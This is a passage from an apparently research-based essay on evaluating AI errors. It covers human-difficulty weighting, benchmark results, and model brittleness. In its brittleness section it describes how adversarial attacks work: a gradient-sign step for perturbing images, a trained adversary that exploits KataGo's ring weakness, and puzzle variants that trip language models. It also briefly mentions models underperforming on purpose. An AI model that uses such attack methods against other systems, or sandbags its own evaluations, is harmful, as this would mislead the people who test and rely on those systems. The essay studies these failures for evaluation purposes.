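In this model, the user is equally accurate on all cases, so the AI's confidence determines which ones they hand over. Replacing a with h makes the rule depend on how easy each case is for humans. With the same β and λ, the user accepts advice at 70% confidence or more when h is 0.95, and at 5% or more when h is 0.30. A rational user would hand over almost all the hard cases, so the AI's accuracy would matter most there. Real users may be less rational. In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, a third of the participants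 dealing with a chatbot also gave it the easy problems, although people were better at them.

The results were mixed even with simulated users. On a dataset for predicting deaths in hospital, the new training lowered a simple model's accuracy from 88.1% to 87.7% and raised the team's expected payoff from 0.694 to 0.760. But expected payoff depends on the model's confidence in the true answer, and the payoff from the decisions themselves fell from 0.800 to 0.765. On most datasets the gains in expected payoff shrank as the penalty for mistakes rose, and Bansal and colleagues warn that accepting every confident recommendation could be dangerous in real settings. The experiments give more support to the principle that accuracy matters most where nobody checks than to any particular set of weights.

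### What each position would have evaluators publish

Those who reject weighting errors by human ease would publish unweighted accuracy along with the prompts, tools and computing budget, and report which failures disappear when these change. They would break results down by whatever makes a task hard for the machine, which for a calculator is the length of the result. Evaluators could also report results by human difficulty, as information for users.

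Supporters of harm weighting would publish the expected harm, the table of weights and the names of the people who set them. They should also give the number of errors at each level of severity, as Wang recommends, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

Those who care most about undetected errors would publish the share of errors that a specified kind of checker misses, with a separate figure for use without checking. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* and propose testing people and AI together. They suggest cheap tests of the AI alone for basic screening, simulated users during development, and real participants close to deployment. They would still test systems such as self-driving cars on their own.

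Measurements involving people can require very large samples. In the example from Amoei and colleagues, a hospital might reject a model if the errors it shares with clinicians exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, and treat the audit as inconclusive if the margin of error includes that limit. A model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

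## Do the errors of current models follow human difficulty?

The diagnostic argument, that failing an easy case shows low ability, depends on whether cases that are easy for people are also easy for models. Within one kind of task they usually are, though the two are only loosely related. Across different kinds of task, models can do better on the ones that people find harder. The clearest example is Humanity's First Exam (Kelly et al., November 2026), the test with the coffee mugs.

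### A test built from embarrassing failures

The researchers collected AI blunders that people had shared on social media, sorted them into skills such as counting objects or reordering letters, and wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain and need no expertise, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. They also ran each question four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong.

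Each of these "seed" questions then got several variants, with different names, order or layout but the same task. The researchers kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it. After the human check and the quality audit, they had 136 families of four prompts each, or 544 prompts in total, of which 316 include an image.

Four people attempted each seed, typically in about a minute, and 90.8% of their answers to the final 136 seeds were correct. Nobody attempted the variants, so human consistency across a family is unknown.

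Eighteen models made six independent attempts, or rollouts, at every prompt, without tools. The usual score, called pass@1, is the share of single attempts that are right. A stricter score, pass^4, is the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all right. If c of the six are right, then

pass^4 = (ways to choose 4 from c) ÷ (ways to choose 4 from 6)

This equals 1 when c is 6, 1/3 when c is 5, 1/15 when c is 4, and 0 when c is lower. The main score multiplies the results for the four prompts in a family:

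family pass^4 = pass^4 (seed) × pass^4 (variant 1) × pass^4 (variant 2) × pass^4 (variant 3)

The score estimates the chance that all 16 attempts, four at each prompt, succeed. A single wrong answer out of 24 lowers a family's score from 1 to 1/3.

| Model | Single attempts right | All 16 attempts right | All 16 right, maths and symbols | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
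| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on the family score. Part of the shortfall for the Claude models comes from refusals and cut-off answers. Without them, Claude Opus 5.5 would score 67.4%. The top five also did better on single attempts than the people, who had no calculators and only one try.

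GPT-6.2 Astra gets a few prompts wrong almost every time and nearly all the others right. If its 2.2% of wrong answers were spread evenly over all prompts, it would get all 16 attempts right on only about 70% of prompts, but it does so on 92.4%. Extra attempts therefore hardly help. It solves 97.8% of prompts in one attempt and 97.9% at least once in four.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that inability rarely explains leading models' failures on these tasks, since the models succeed at least once in 16 attempts on nearly every family. This standard is generous, because a model can meet it by solving just one of a family's four prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times. Inability explains those failures at least as well as carelessness does.

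Even so, failing one prompt only weakly predicts failing the others in its family. Gemini 4 Carbon had a pass^4 of 93.8% on individual prompts. Its family score was 80.5%, close to the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four prompts in a family were unrelated. When one of the top 12 models made any error in a family, it usually failed only one of the four prompts.

However, different models often failed the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong attempts. Something about that variant's image or wording was hard for models in general, although the researchers had checked that the task was the same as in the other three variants.

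Someone who cannot count the mugs in one clear picture will probably struggle with the next picture too, but a model that miscounts once may well count correctly next time. A single easy failure is therefore poor evidence that a model generally can't count, which weakens the diagnostic argument for penalizing such failures more heavily.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Many wrong answers were nearly right, with a count off by one or a single wrong element. In 8% of cases, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question whose details had changed. Claude Fable 5.2 labeled the causes, and Gemini 4 Carbon assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

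Extra reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort cut its family score from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and symbols, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

### People and models in opposite order

People were least accurate on the seeds about maths and symbols (76%) and most accurate on those about vision (84%). Models were most accurate on maths and symbols (98%) and least accurate on vision (83%). Kelly and colleagues also ranked 19 narrower skills by human accuracy and by model accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.64, where 1 means the orders match and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest skills for people and among the hardest for models.

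The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 19 skills. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.25 to −0.85, so the relationship is fairly certain to be negative but could be weak or strong.

The two rankings also use different questions, which is a larger problem. The human figures cover all 315 candidate seeds, including those that the researchers later dropped because too few people solved them, while the model figures cover only the 136 that remained. Dropping the seeds that people failed would raise human accuracy most in the skills where it was lowest, so human accuracy would probably differ less between skills on the final set. The five models used in writing the questions ranked the categories in the same order on all 315 candidates. This makes the model ranking more trustworthy, although the researchers had chosen the questions to make those models fail.

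Within the final set, human agreement did not predict model accuracy either. Models got 89% of attempts right on seeds that all four people solved and 93% on seeds that three of the four solved. This comparison was unlikely to show a positive link, because every seed left in the test is easy for people and, with so few people per seed, the difference between three and four successes is largely luck.

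### Studies in which people and models struggle together

Most studies of a single kind of task find a positive correlation between human difficulty and model errors. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tested 120 people and eight models on 160 very short stories. They saw only the beginning and end of a story and chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each person answered 40 of the stories, and each model answered all 160. After adjusting for story length, the correlation between the share of people and the share of models that answered a story correctly was 0.67.

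When at least three quarters of the models failed an item, people were right only 48.7% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Some of these items may have debatable answers. People and models would then be marked wrong together because of the answer key, which would inflate the correlation. Borderline cases are likely because the builders of the source dataset used an older language model to pick explanations that were hard to tell apart.

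The link is weaker in competition mathematics. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 500 problems from each of two collections with human-based difficulty ratings. The models' error rates correlated with the ratings at 0.35 in one collection and 0.54 in the other. Both correlations are well above the null result for ChatGPT 3.5 on school mathematics.

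Models and people can be about equally accurate yet make very different errors. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on 1,200 video clips in which objects roll, fall or collide, and the viewer has to predict whether two of them will touch. About 100 people had already judged each clip. The best system, V-JEPA2, was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for people. But its majority answer differed from the human majority on 26.4% of clips, whereas the majorities of two random halves of the human group differed on only 4.8%. The correlation between human and model difficulty was 0.38.

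V-JEPA2 did better than people when objects were linked together and worse when dominoes fell. On the clips that fewer than half of people got right, people averaged 30.7%, which is below chance, because something in the clips misled them. The system was not misled in the same way, but it scored 50.4%, which is no better than chance, so it had not solved those clips either. V-JEPA2 is also a fairly small video model with a classifier trained on top, so the result may not apply to the large chatbots in Humanity's First Exam.

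Word puzzles offer much better data on human difficulty. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested models on 58 puzzles from the New York Times Spelling Bee, in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters. The newspaper's figures cover 10,000 players per puzzle. Models more often missed the words that fewer players found, with rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.42.

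"Data" was a striking exception: about 91% of players found it, but the models missed it in 94% of trials. "Papa" and "loll" showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that models miss words with unusual letter patterns when no surrounding sentence suggests them. The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because players could use hints and 30 of the 39 model set-ups used Qwen3 models. Even the best of these found only 23% of the valid words, so a high average miss rate was to be expected for almost any word.

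A newer puzzle study shows that a model can follow human difficulty and still make many of its errors on easier items. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. "Advocaat", for example, is a lawyer, a drink similar to eggnog and the surname of a football coach. Three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles, and models were generally more accurate on puzzles that more people had solved. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.8% overall and 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that nobody had solved, so about half of its errors were on puzzles that at least one person had solved.

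Those figures imply that it solved about 93% of the other 157. Its error rate was roughly four times as high on the puzzles that defeated everyone, but there were fewer of these, so nearly half of its errors were on puzzles that at least one person had solved. A positive correlation does not guarantee that a model makes no errors on the easiest cases, which count most in an ease-weighted score.

Some studies compare whole tasks or types of sentence instead of individual questions. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 pairs of text task and language. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that sentence structures that are hard for people are also hard for models, although strong models beat people on some, such as deeply nested clauses.

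Other work found almost no relationship between human difficulty and model errors. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared difficulty estimated from model answers with several human-based measures and found little or no positive correlation on most datasets. Some of those measures were indirect, such as question length or the number of reasoning steps, so the result is weaker evidence than a comparison with people's answers would be. *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, which studied automatic marking of short answers, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed and how well models matched their marks.

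### Why the sign can change

Within one kind of task, the features that make an item harder for people often make it harder for models as well. For example, adding numbers with more digits gives both people and models more chances to make a mistake. But different kinds of task draw on different strengths. People have excellent vision but easily lose their place in a long string of letters, while the reverse is true of current models. In a test that mixes pictures with symbol puzzles, human and model difficulty can therefore be negatively correlated across tasks even if they are positively correlated within each task. The tasks in *HUME* all involved text, which may be why its correlation across tasks was positive.

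The way researchers choose items can have the same effect. Suppose that one task is counting objects in pictures and another is solving letter puzzles, and that adding objects or letters makes an item harder for both people and models. Test writers keep adding them until some model fails. That might take eight objects, which 95% of people still count correctly, but 40 letters, which only 75% of people can handle. If newer models then solve 98% of the letter puzzles and 83% of the pictures, the pictures will be easier for people and the letter puzzles easier for models, even though items with more objects or letters are still harder for both within each task.

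Something like this may have happened in Humanity's First Exam. People got only 76% of the supposedly elementary maths and symbols questions right, and a reviewer attributed nearly all the human errors in the test to the people, not to faulty questions. In one case, three of four people left out or added a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence, a task that is easy to understand but fiddly to do by hand. If question writers had to make symbol questions fiddly before any model failed them, the choice of questions would have lowered human accuracy in an area where models are strong.

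The way the questions were chosen probably does not explain the whole reversal. New models that were not used to choose the questions still count objects poorly, and extra reasoning barely helps. But the −0.64 figure describes a collection of known weak spots, so it should not be used to predict how human and model difficulty relate in everyday questions. To learn that, evaluators would have to give people and models the same random sample of ordinary requests, with text and images in realistic proportions.

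The mixture of tasks in a test matters more for ease weighting than any single correlation. In a test of contest mathematics, an error on a problem that most people solve is some evidence of lower ability, because the difficulty scales for humans and models overlap. If the test also includes pictures, weighting human-easy items more heavily mostly gives more weight to vision. A model could then fall in the ranking without being any worse at mathematics, which may be reasonable for a general assistant but is misleading for a tool that only does algebra.

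### An earlier warning from 2024

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examined the same problem in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The researchers used five text tasks: adding numbers, unscrambling words, answering questions about the locations and sizes of cities, answering science questions, and transforming information such as lists and timetables. For each task, they chose a measure of difficulty and converted it to the percentage of people expected to fail. For instance, they expected 18% of people to fail to unscramble "efe" and 50% to fail to unscramble "ngiotuq". They phrased each request in 15 ways.

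The models' errors followed human difficulty in that every model's accuracy fell as items became harder for people. But the models failed some of the simplest items, so there was no range of easy questions for which users could safely rely on them. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones. The main exception was the easy science questions, on which GPT-4 was almost perfect.

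The larger, more heavily trained models also declined to answer less often. Later models more often gave a plausible wrong answer where early ones had avoided the question or produced something that was plainly not an answer. In a separate experiment, people who judged whether models' answers were correct frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. The researchers found no range of easy questions in which either the models made no mistakes or people reliably spotted them. Co-author Wout Schellaert concluded in AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that supervision by users was not the solution.

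The experiment supports the claim that people miss many errors on hard cases, but not the claim that they catch most errors on easy ones. It also suggests that the 90% catch rate for hard cases in the first office example is too high, although the participants were not trained staff checking work in their own field.

Shortly after publication, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures in newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes showed that the problem persisted, but not how common it was.

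Since then, models have become much more reliable on easy text questions. The questions in Humanity's First Exam were chosen because earlier models had failed them, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a family score of 98.3% on maths and symbols. Scores also rose among models that were not used to choose the questions, from 54.2% on the whole test for GPT-5.6 Sol to 86.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The 2024 finding that newer models improve mainly on harder items no longer describes the leading systems.

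This reliability depends on giving the model time to reason. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on maths and symbols drops to 57.2%. Zhou and colleagues also tested only text, whereas most of the remaining failures on easy cases in the newer test involve images. The finding about human checkers is harder to update because it concerns the mistakes of older models. Mistakes that are rarer and closer to the right answer, such as a count off by one, could well be harder to notice.

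### Human difficulty inside the model

In mathematics and programming, at least, models seem to have information about which problems are easy, so a lack of it doesn't seem to explain why they fail easy ones. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, recorded the internal activity of 60 models after they received a problem but before they wrote anything. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of these internal values, to predict how hard the problem was for people.

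The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty ratings calculated from people's results on American Mathematics Competitions problems. On programming contests, the best correlation was 0.81. Larger models generally gave better predictions. On school-level problems rated from the results of other AI models, the best correlation was 0.58. This comparison is hard to interpret because both the problems and the source of the ratings differed.

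A follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), removed this difference by using the same competition problems for both measures. It fitted one probe to human difficulty and another to the model's own success rate. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success. The models' internal activity thus contained clearer information about which problems people find hard than about which ones the models would get wrong.

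Some of this information is in the wording of the problem. A method that used only which words appeared, without a language model, reached a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty. The probes did better, but a high correlation does not show that a model has anything like a teacher's understanding of where students struggle.

The gap between human and model difficulty also grew with more reasoning. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the correlation between predicted and actual success fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. Over the same range, the link between the probe's predicted model difficulty and human difficulty weakened from about 0.65 to 0.45. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of difficulty diverge as models solve more of the problems that are hard for people. Part of the drop may also occur because there is less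 variation to predict when fewer failures remain and each problem has only five attempts to measure them.

Models do much worse when someone asks them how hard a question is. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates matched students' real difficulties poorly and that larger models were not reliably better. Different models tended to give similar estimates. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) used questions from a large reading and writing test and found that GPT 5.4 tended to rate them as easier than they were for people.

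Evaluators who lack human data should therefore not ask a chatbot to supply the values of h. A probe fitted to a sample of problems with known human results would be a better substitute, at least for problems of the same kind. However, the evidence for probes comes from mathematics and programming. Most of the remaining failures on cases that are easy for humans are in vision, where evaluators would still need to show the pictures to people.

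## What easy failures reveal about brittleness

An easy failure may be an isolated gap that affects one odd input, or the result of a weakness that affects many similar inputs. Failing one prompt in Humanity's First Exam only weakly predicted failing its variants, which points to isolated gaps. Other researchers have found failures that come back in a new form after each repair. Such recurring failures are signs of brittleness, a tendency to fail when an input changes in ways that should not matter. Setting aside models that underperform on purpose, researchers can distinguish brittleness from isolated gaps by varying irrelevant details, training the failure away and trying to bring it back, or checking how the model does on ordinary inputs.

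### Altered pictures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly to people, so that a model gets it wrong. For image classifiers, attackers can calculate the alteration from the model's loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the right label. The gradient of the loss shows, for each value in the picture, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. Training uses gradients to adjust the model so that the loss falls. An attack leaves the model as it is and adjusts the picture so that the loss rises. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the standard step, which in simplified form is

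new change = clip(old change + α × sign(gradient of the loss))

The sign keeps only the direction for each value, α is the step size, and "clip" stops any value from moving more than 8/255 of the full brightness range away from the original. The attack repeats this step several times.

Such small changes can matter because they add up. The researchers used CIFAR10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 values. Suppose a model's score for "horse" were a weighted sum of those values, with every weight equal to 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each value by 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the score would reduce it by 3,072 × 8/255 × 0.01, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.02. A model can therefore stay accurate under ordinary noise and still fail when someone chooses the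 changes to mislead it.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues disputed this account of adversarial errors as a defect, an excessive sensitivity to meaningless patterns, in their 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered pictures so that a trained model assigned them to the wrong class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a new model on the result. To a person, the new labels looked like mistakes. Yet the new model did far better than chance on unaltered pictures with correct labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to predict the class, although people do not use them.

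If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an adversarial error is weak evidence of how a model will do on ordinary pictures, where the same patterns help it. The results from Bartoldson and colleagues fit this explanation. The best conventional classifiers get nearly 100% of ordinary CIFAR10 pictures right. The model Bartoldson and colleagues trained to resist attacks got 93.68% of ordinary pictures right and 73.71% of attacked ones, a record in 2024. Resisting attacks may have required the model to give up some useful patterns, although its lower accuracy on ordinary pictures could have other causes.

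An error on an altered picture is an easy failure only if people can still tell what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this for the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that their model got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled them. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 pictures were invalid, some because they had become too ambiguous to classify. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong label, because the attack had in effect changed the object shown.

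More than a quarter of the model's recorded errors were on pictures that no longer clearly showed what the label said. Removing those pictures raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. Both human figures assume that people would correctly label every picture the model got right. The remaining gap of 17 points suggests that the weakness is real. But an evaluator who measured human ease, h, on the original photographs would give errors on the invalid pictures some of the heaviest penalties in the test. Evaluators have to measure h on the pictures the model received, ideally with more than three people and with people from outside the research team.

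Training against attacks has repaired part of the weakness, but slowly and with a great deal of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the previous record by about three points. They estimated that matching human accuracy with existing methods would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Their projected accuracy levels off near 90%, close to the human estimate, which suggests that many of the errors that more computing power could never fix come from invalid pictures.

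### Superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them, which removes them from the board. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in "visits". In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate that one version needs 64 visits per move to play at a superhuman level.

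A program trained only to exploit KataGo beat a 2022 version in 97% of games, although KataGo was using 4,096 visits per move. KataGo misjudges whether its own stones are safe when they form a ring, and the attacker won by provoking this mistake and capturing them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attacker could win even when KataGo used ten million visits. One of the researchers also learned the strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to defeat several superhuman programs. Although KataGo plays far better than any human, this failure was an easy one. The attacker loses to human amateurs, and Tseng and colleagues say that even novices can easily learn to defend against its strategy.

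KataGo's developer tried to repair the program by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. Tseng and colleagues tried two other repairs. In the first, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second was a new program built around a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They tried this in case the usual convolutional networks had failed because they combine information from small neighbourhoods. The table shows how often each program lost to an attacker trained or adapted to beat it.

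| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program with more search | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after practice on newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

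(The figure of 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same project.) The repairs worked well against the attacks that the programs had trained on. The December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original attacker, and the program from the nine rounds won most of its games against each earlier attacker in the series. But a separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that program, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits. When the defender searched more, using 4,096 visits, this attacker won only 4%.

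Most of the new attacks still relied on rings, with differences in size and shape that a human player would hardly notice. One attack that didn't involve rings got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained why the ring problem is so persistent. Rings come in an enormous number of variations, they rarely occur when the program plays itself, and what it learns from ordinary fights between large groups does not carry over well. Each attacker finds and exploits one or two of the many remaining flaws. The failure is therefore a general weakness within a narrow region of the game, and fixing one example does not fix similar ones.

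The weakness is a poor measure of how well KataGo plays ordinary games. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, winning the deciding game by cautiously securing territory. According to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), people in the Go world had generally expected him to lose, and KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals given the same head start.

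It is unclear whether the latest versions still have the weakness. KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026, and nobody seems to have published a test of the ring attacks on the new networks. The result for the earlier transformer program is a reason to doubt that changing the architecture alone fixes the weakness.

An evaluation based on ordinary games would have missed all this, however heavily it weighted easy errors, because weights have no effect on errors the test does not contain. Finding the failure took a deliberate search. How much it matters depends on who chooses the inputs. Dangerous rings will seldom come up between friendly players, but an opponent who knows about them can bring them about in game after game. The repairs also show that evaluators should test with fresh variants, because a program trained on a published failure may pass the old test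 and still fail on similar positions.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

Language models have failed in similar ways on short word problems. One example is "Alice has four brothers and one sister. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is two, because Alice is also his sister. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the leading models tested answered questions of this form correctly less than 20% of the time.

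A longer version of the study, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), examines how much the results depend on the numbers of brothers and sisters. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version of the problem and almost never on another, although both require the same reasoning. To see whether models were failing at a basic step, the researchers kept Alice's family but asked instead how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original. Models that had failed the original did well on all three, so they could add small numbers and keep track of who was a girl, but they failed to combine these steps.

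Averages and ease-weighted scores can both hide this kind of brittleness. If model A solves each of four versions half the time, while model B always solves two and never solves the others, the models have the same accuracy. They also have the same ease-weighted error rate if the versions are equally easy for people. B would even do better on a score that rewards consistency on single prompts, such as the average chance of getting four attempts at the same version all right, which is 50% for B and 6% for A. To show the difference, evaluators need to report the spread between versions or the result on the worst one. Asking B again would not correct its failures. Nezhurina and colleagues found that the most common answer on low-scoring versions was usually wrong, so a majority vote would usually have been wrong too.

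The evidence on repairs resembles the evidence from Go. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released after the puzzle became public, solved the original versions nearly every time, but its accuracy dropped sharply on a closely related puzzle that featured both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspected that its training data included examples of the original. When they trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on versions of the original puzzle, they produced a similar pattern. Its accuracy rose from near zero to nearly perfect on most of those versions, but it still did badly on the puzzle with Alice and Bob. The experiment shows that a model can pass a simple test after a very narrow repair, though it doesn't establish that this happened to Claude.

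Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better but were still inconsistent. Because the original puzzles might have leaked into training data, the researchers rewrote the question to ask about male and female friends instead of siblings. DeepSeek-R1 solved 58.8% of these and o1-mini 52.9%, and their accuracy varied widely between versions of the question. OpenAI's o1-preview scored above 70% and varied much less, although the researchers could not rule out that it had trained on similar puzzles.

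Among eight reasoning models listed in the paper, accuracy on the friends puzzle barely correlated with accuracy on *MATH-500* (0.08), but it correlated more strongly with accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (0.62). Eight models are too few for a reliable estimate, and one scored 94.3% on *MATH-500* but only 0.3% on the puzzle. A smaller model of the same type scored 10.7% on the puzzle, so the near-zero score may reflect a quirk of that one model. Benchmarks also differ from everyday requests, so the study does not show whether models that fail the puzzle make more mistakes in ordinary use.

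### Famous puzzles made trivial

In a well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They cannot, and proving it takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the puzzle is trivial, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon.

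Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made 97 "unpuzzles" in this way, changing as little of the wording as possible. All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the trivial versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% on the originals to 17.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. Many wrong answers reproduced parts of the solution to the famous puzzle. For 22 of the 97 unpuzzles, o1's wrong answer was almost exactly the original solution.

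To test whether the familiar wording was the cause, the researchers took 64 unpuzzles with answers that were easy to mark and changed the setting. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the nine models.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
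| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better in the new setting, so resemblance to the original was at least part of the problem. GPT-4o recovered about three quarters of its loss, but o1 recovered only a third, so some of o1's errors must have another cause. On this smaller set, o3 did slightly better on the trivial puzzles than on the famous ones, so the effect was already fading in the best model tested.

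The failure affects many different puzzles and has a recognisable trigger, a question that closely resembles a famous one but has a different answer. That makes it relevant to ordinary work where an unusual case looks like a textbook case, such as a standard contract with one altered clause, although the experiment did not test such cases. People may make the same mistake. Someone who knows the chameleon puzzle might answer "no" from memory, whereas someone who has never seen it would have to read the numbers. So h for an unpuzzle could be lower among puzzle enthusiasts than among beginners.

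Malek and colleagues also found a more predictable kind of failure on tasks that are simple but tedious. When o1 had to choose which of four sets of values made a logical formula true, it was always right on short formulas but right only 35% of the time on the longest ones, compared with 25% for guessing. The longer formulas followed the same rules but gave o1 more chances to make a mistake. Users can learn something about ordinary inputs from this kind of failure, because it suggests that accuracy will also fall on other long, repetitive tasks.

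Both sets of puzzle results describe models from 2025 or earlier. Current models would probably do much better on these puzzles, given the leading models' scores on the text questions in Humanity's First Exam. But models in that test also sometimes answered the familiar version of a question whose details had changed, so the tendency has not disappeared.

### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

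*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models for brittleness on questions closer to professional work. The questions were 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a single correct answer. A second version of each problem added a passage, typically about 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the solution. Each model answered each version ten times, and was asked to explain its answer five of those times.

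The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points, while Claude Sonnet 4's barely changed.

Nothing tried in the experiment closed the accuracy gap between answers given with and without the passage. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points in both conditions. The passage lowered accuracy by 11.4 points in models that reason by default and by 13.9 points in models with no reasoning mode, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The wrong answers were also hard to recognise from their form, because the models had mostly reasoned coherently from a mistaken starting point. The final answer followed from the written reasoning in 84.6% of cases with the passage and 85.9% without it.

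Before checking where the passage hurt performance, Akimitsu had the models rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table groups the results by each model's own rating of the version without the passage.

| Model's rating of the problem | Right without the passage | Right with the passage | Never solved without the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 14.2% |
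| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 42.3% |

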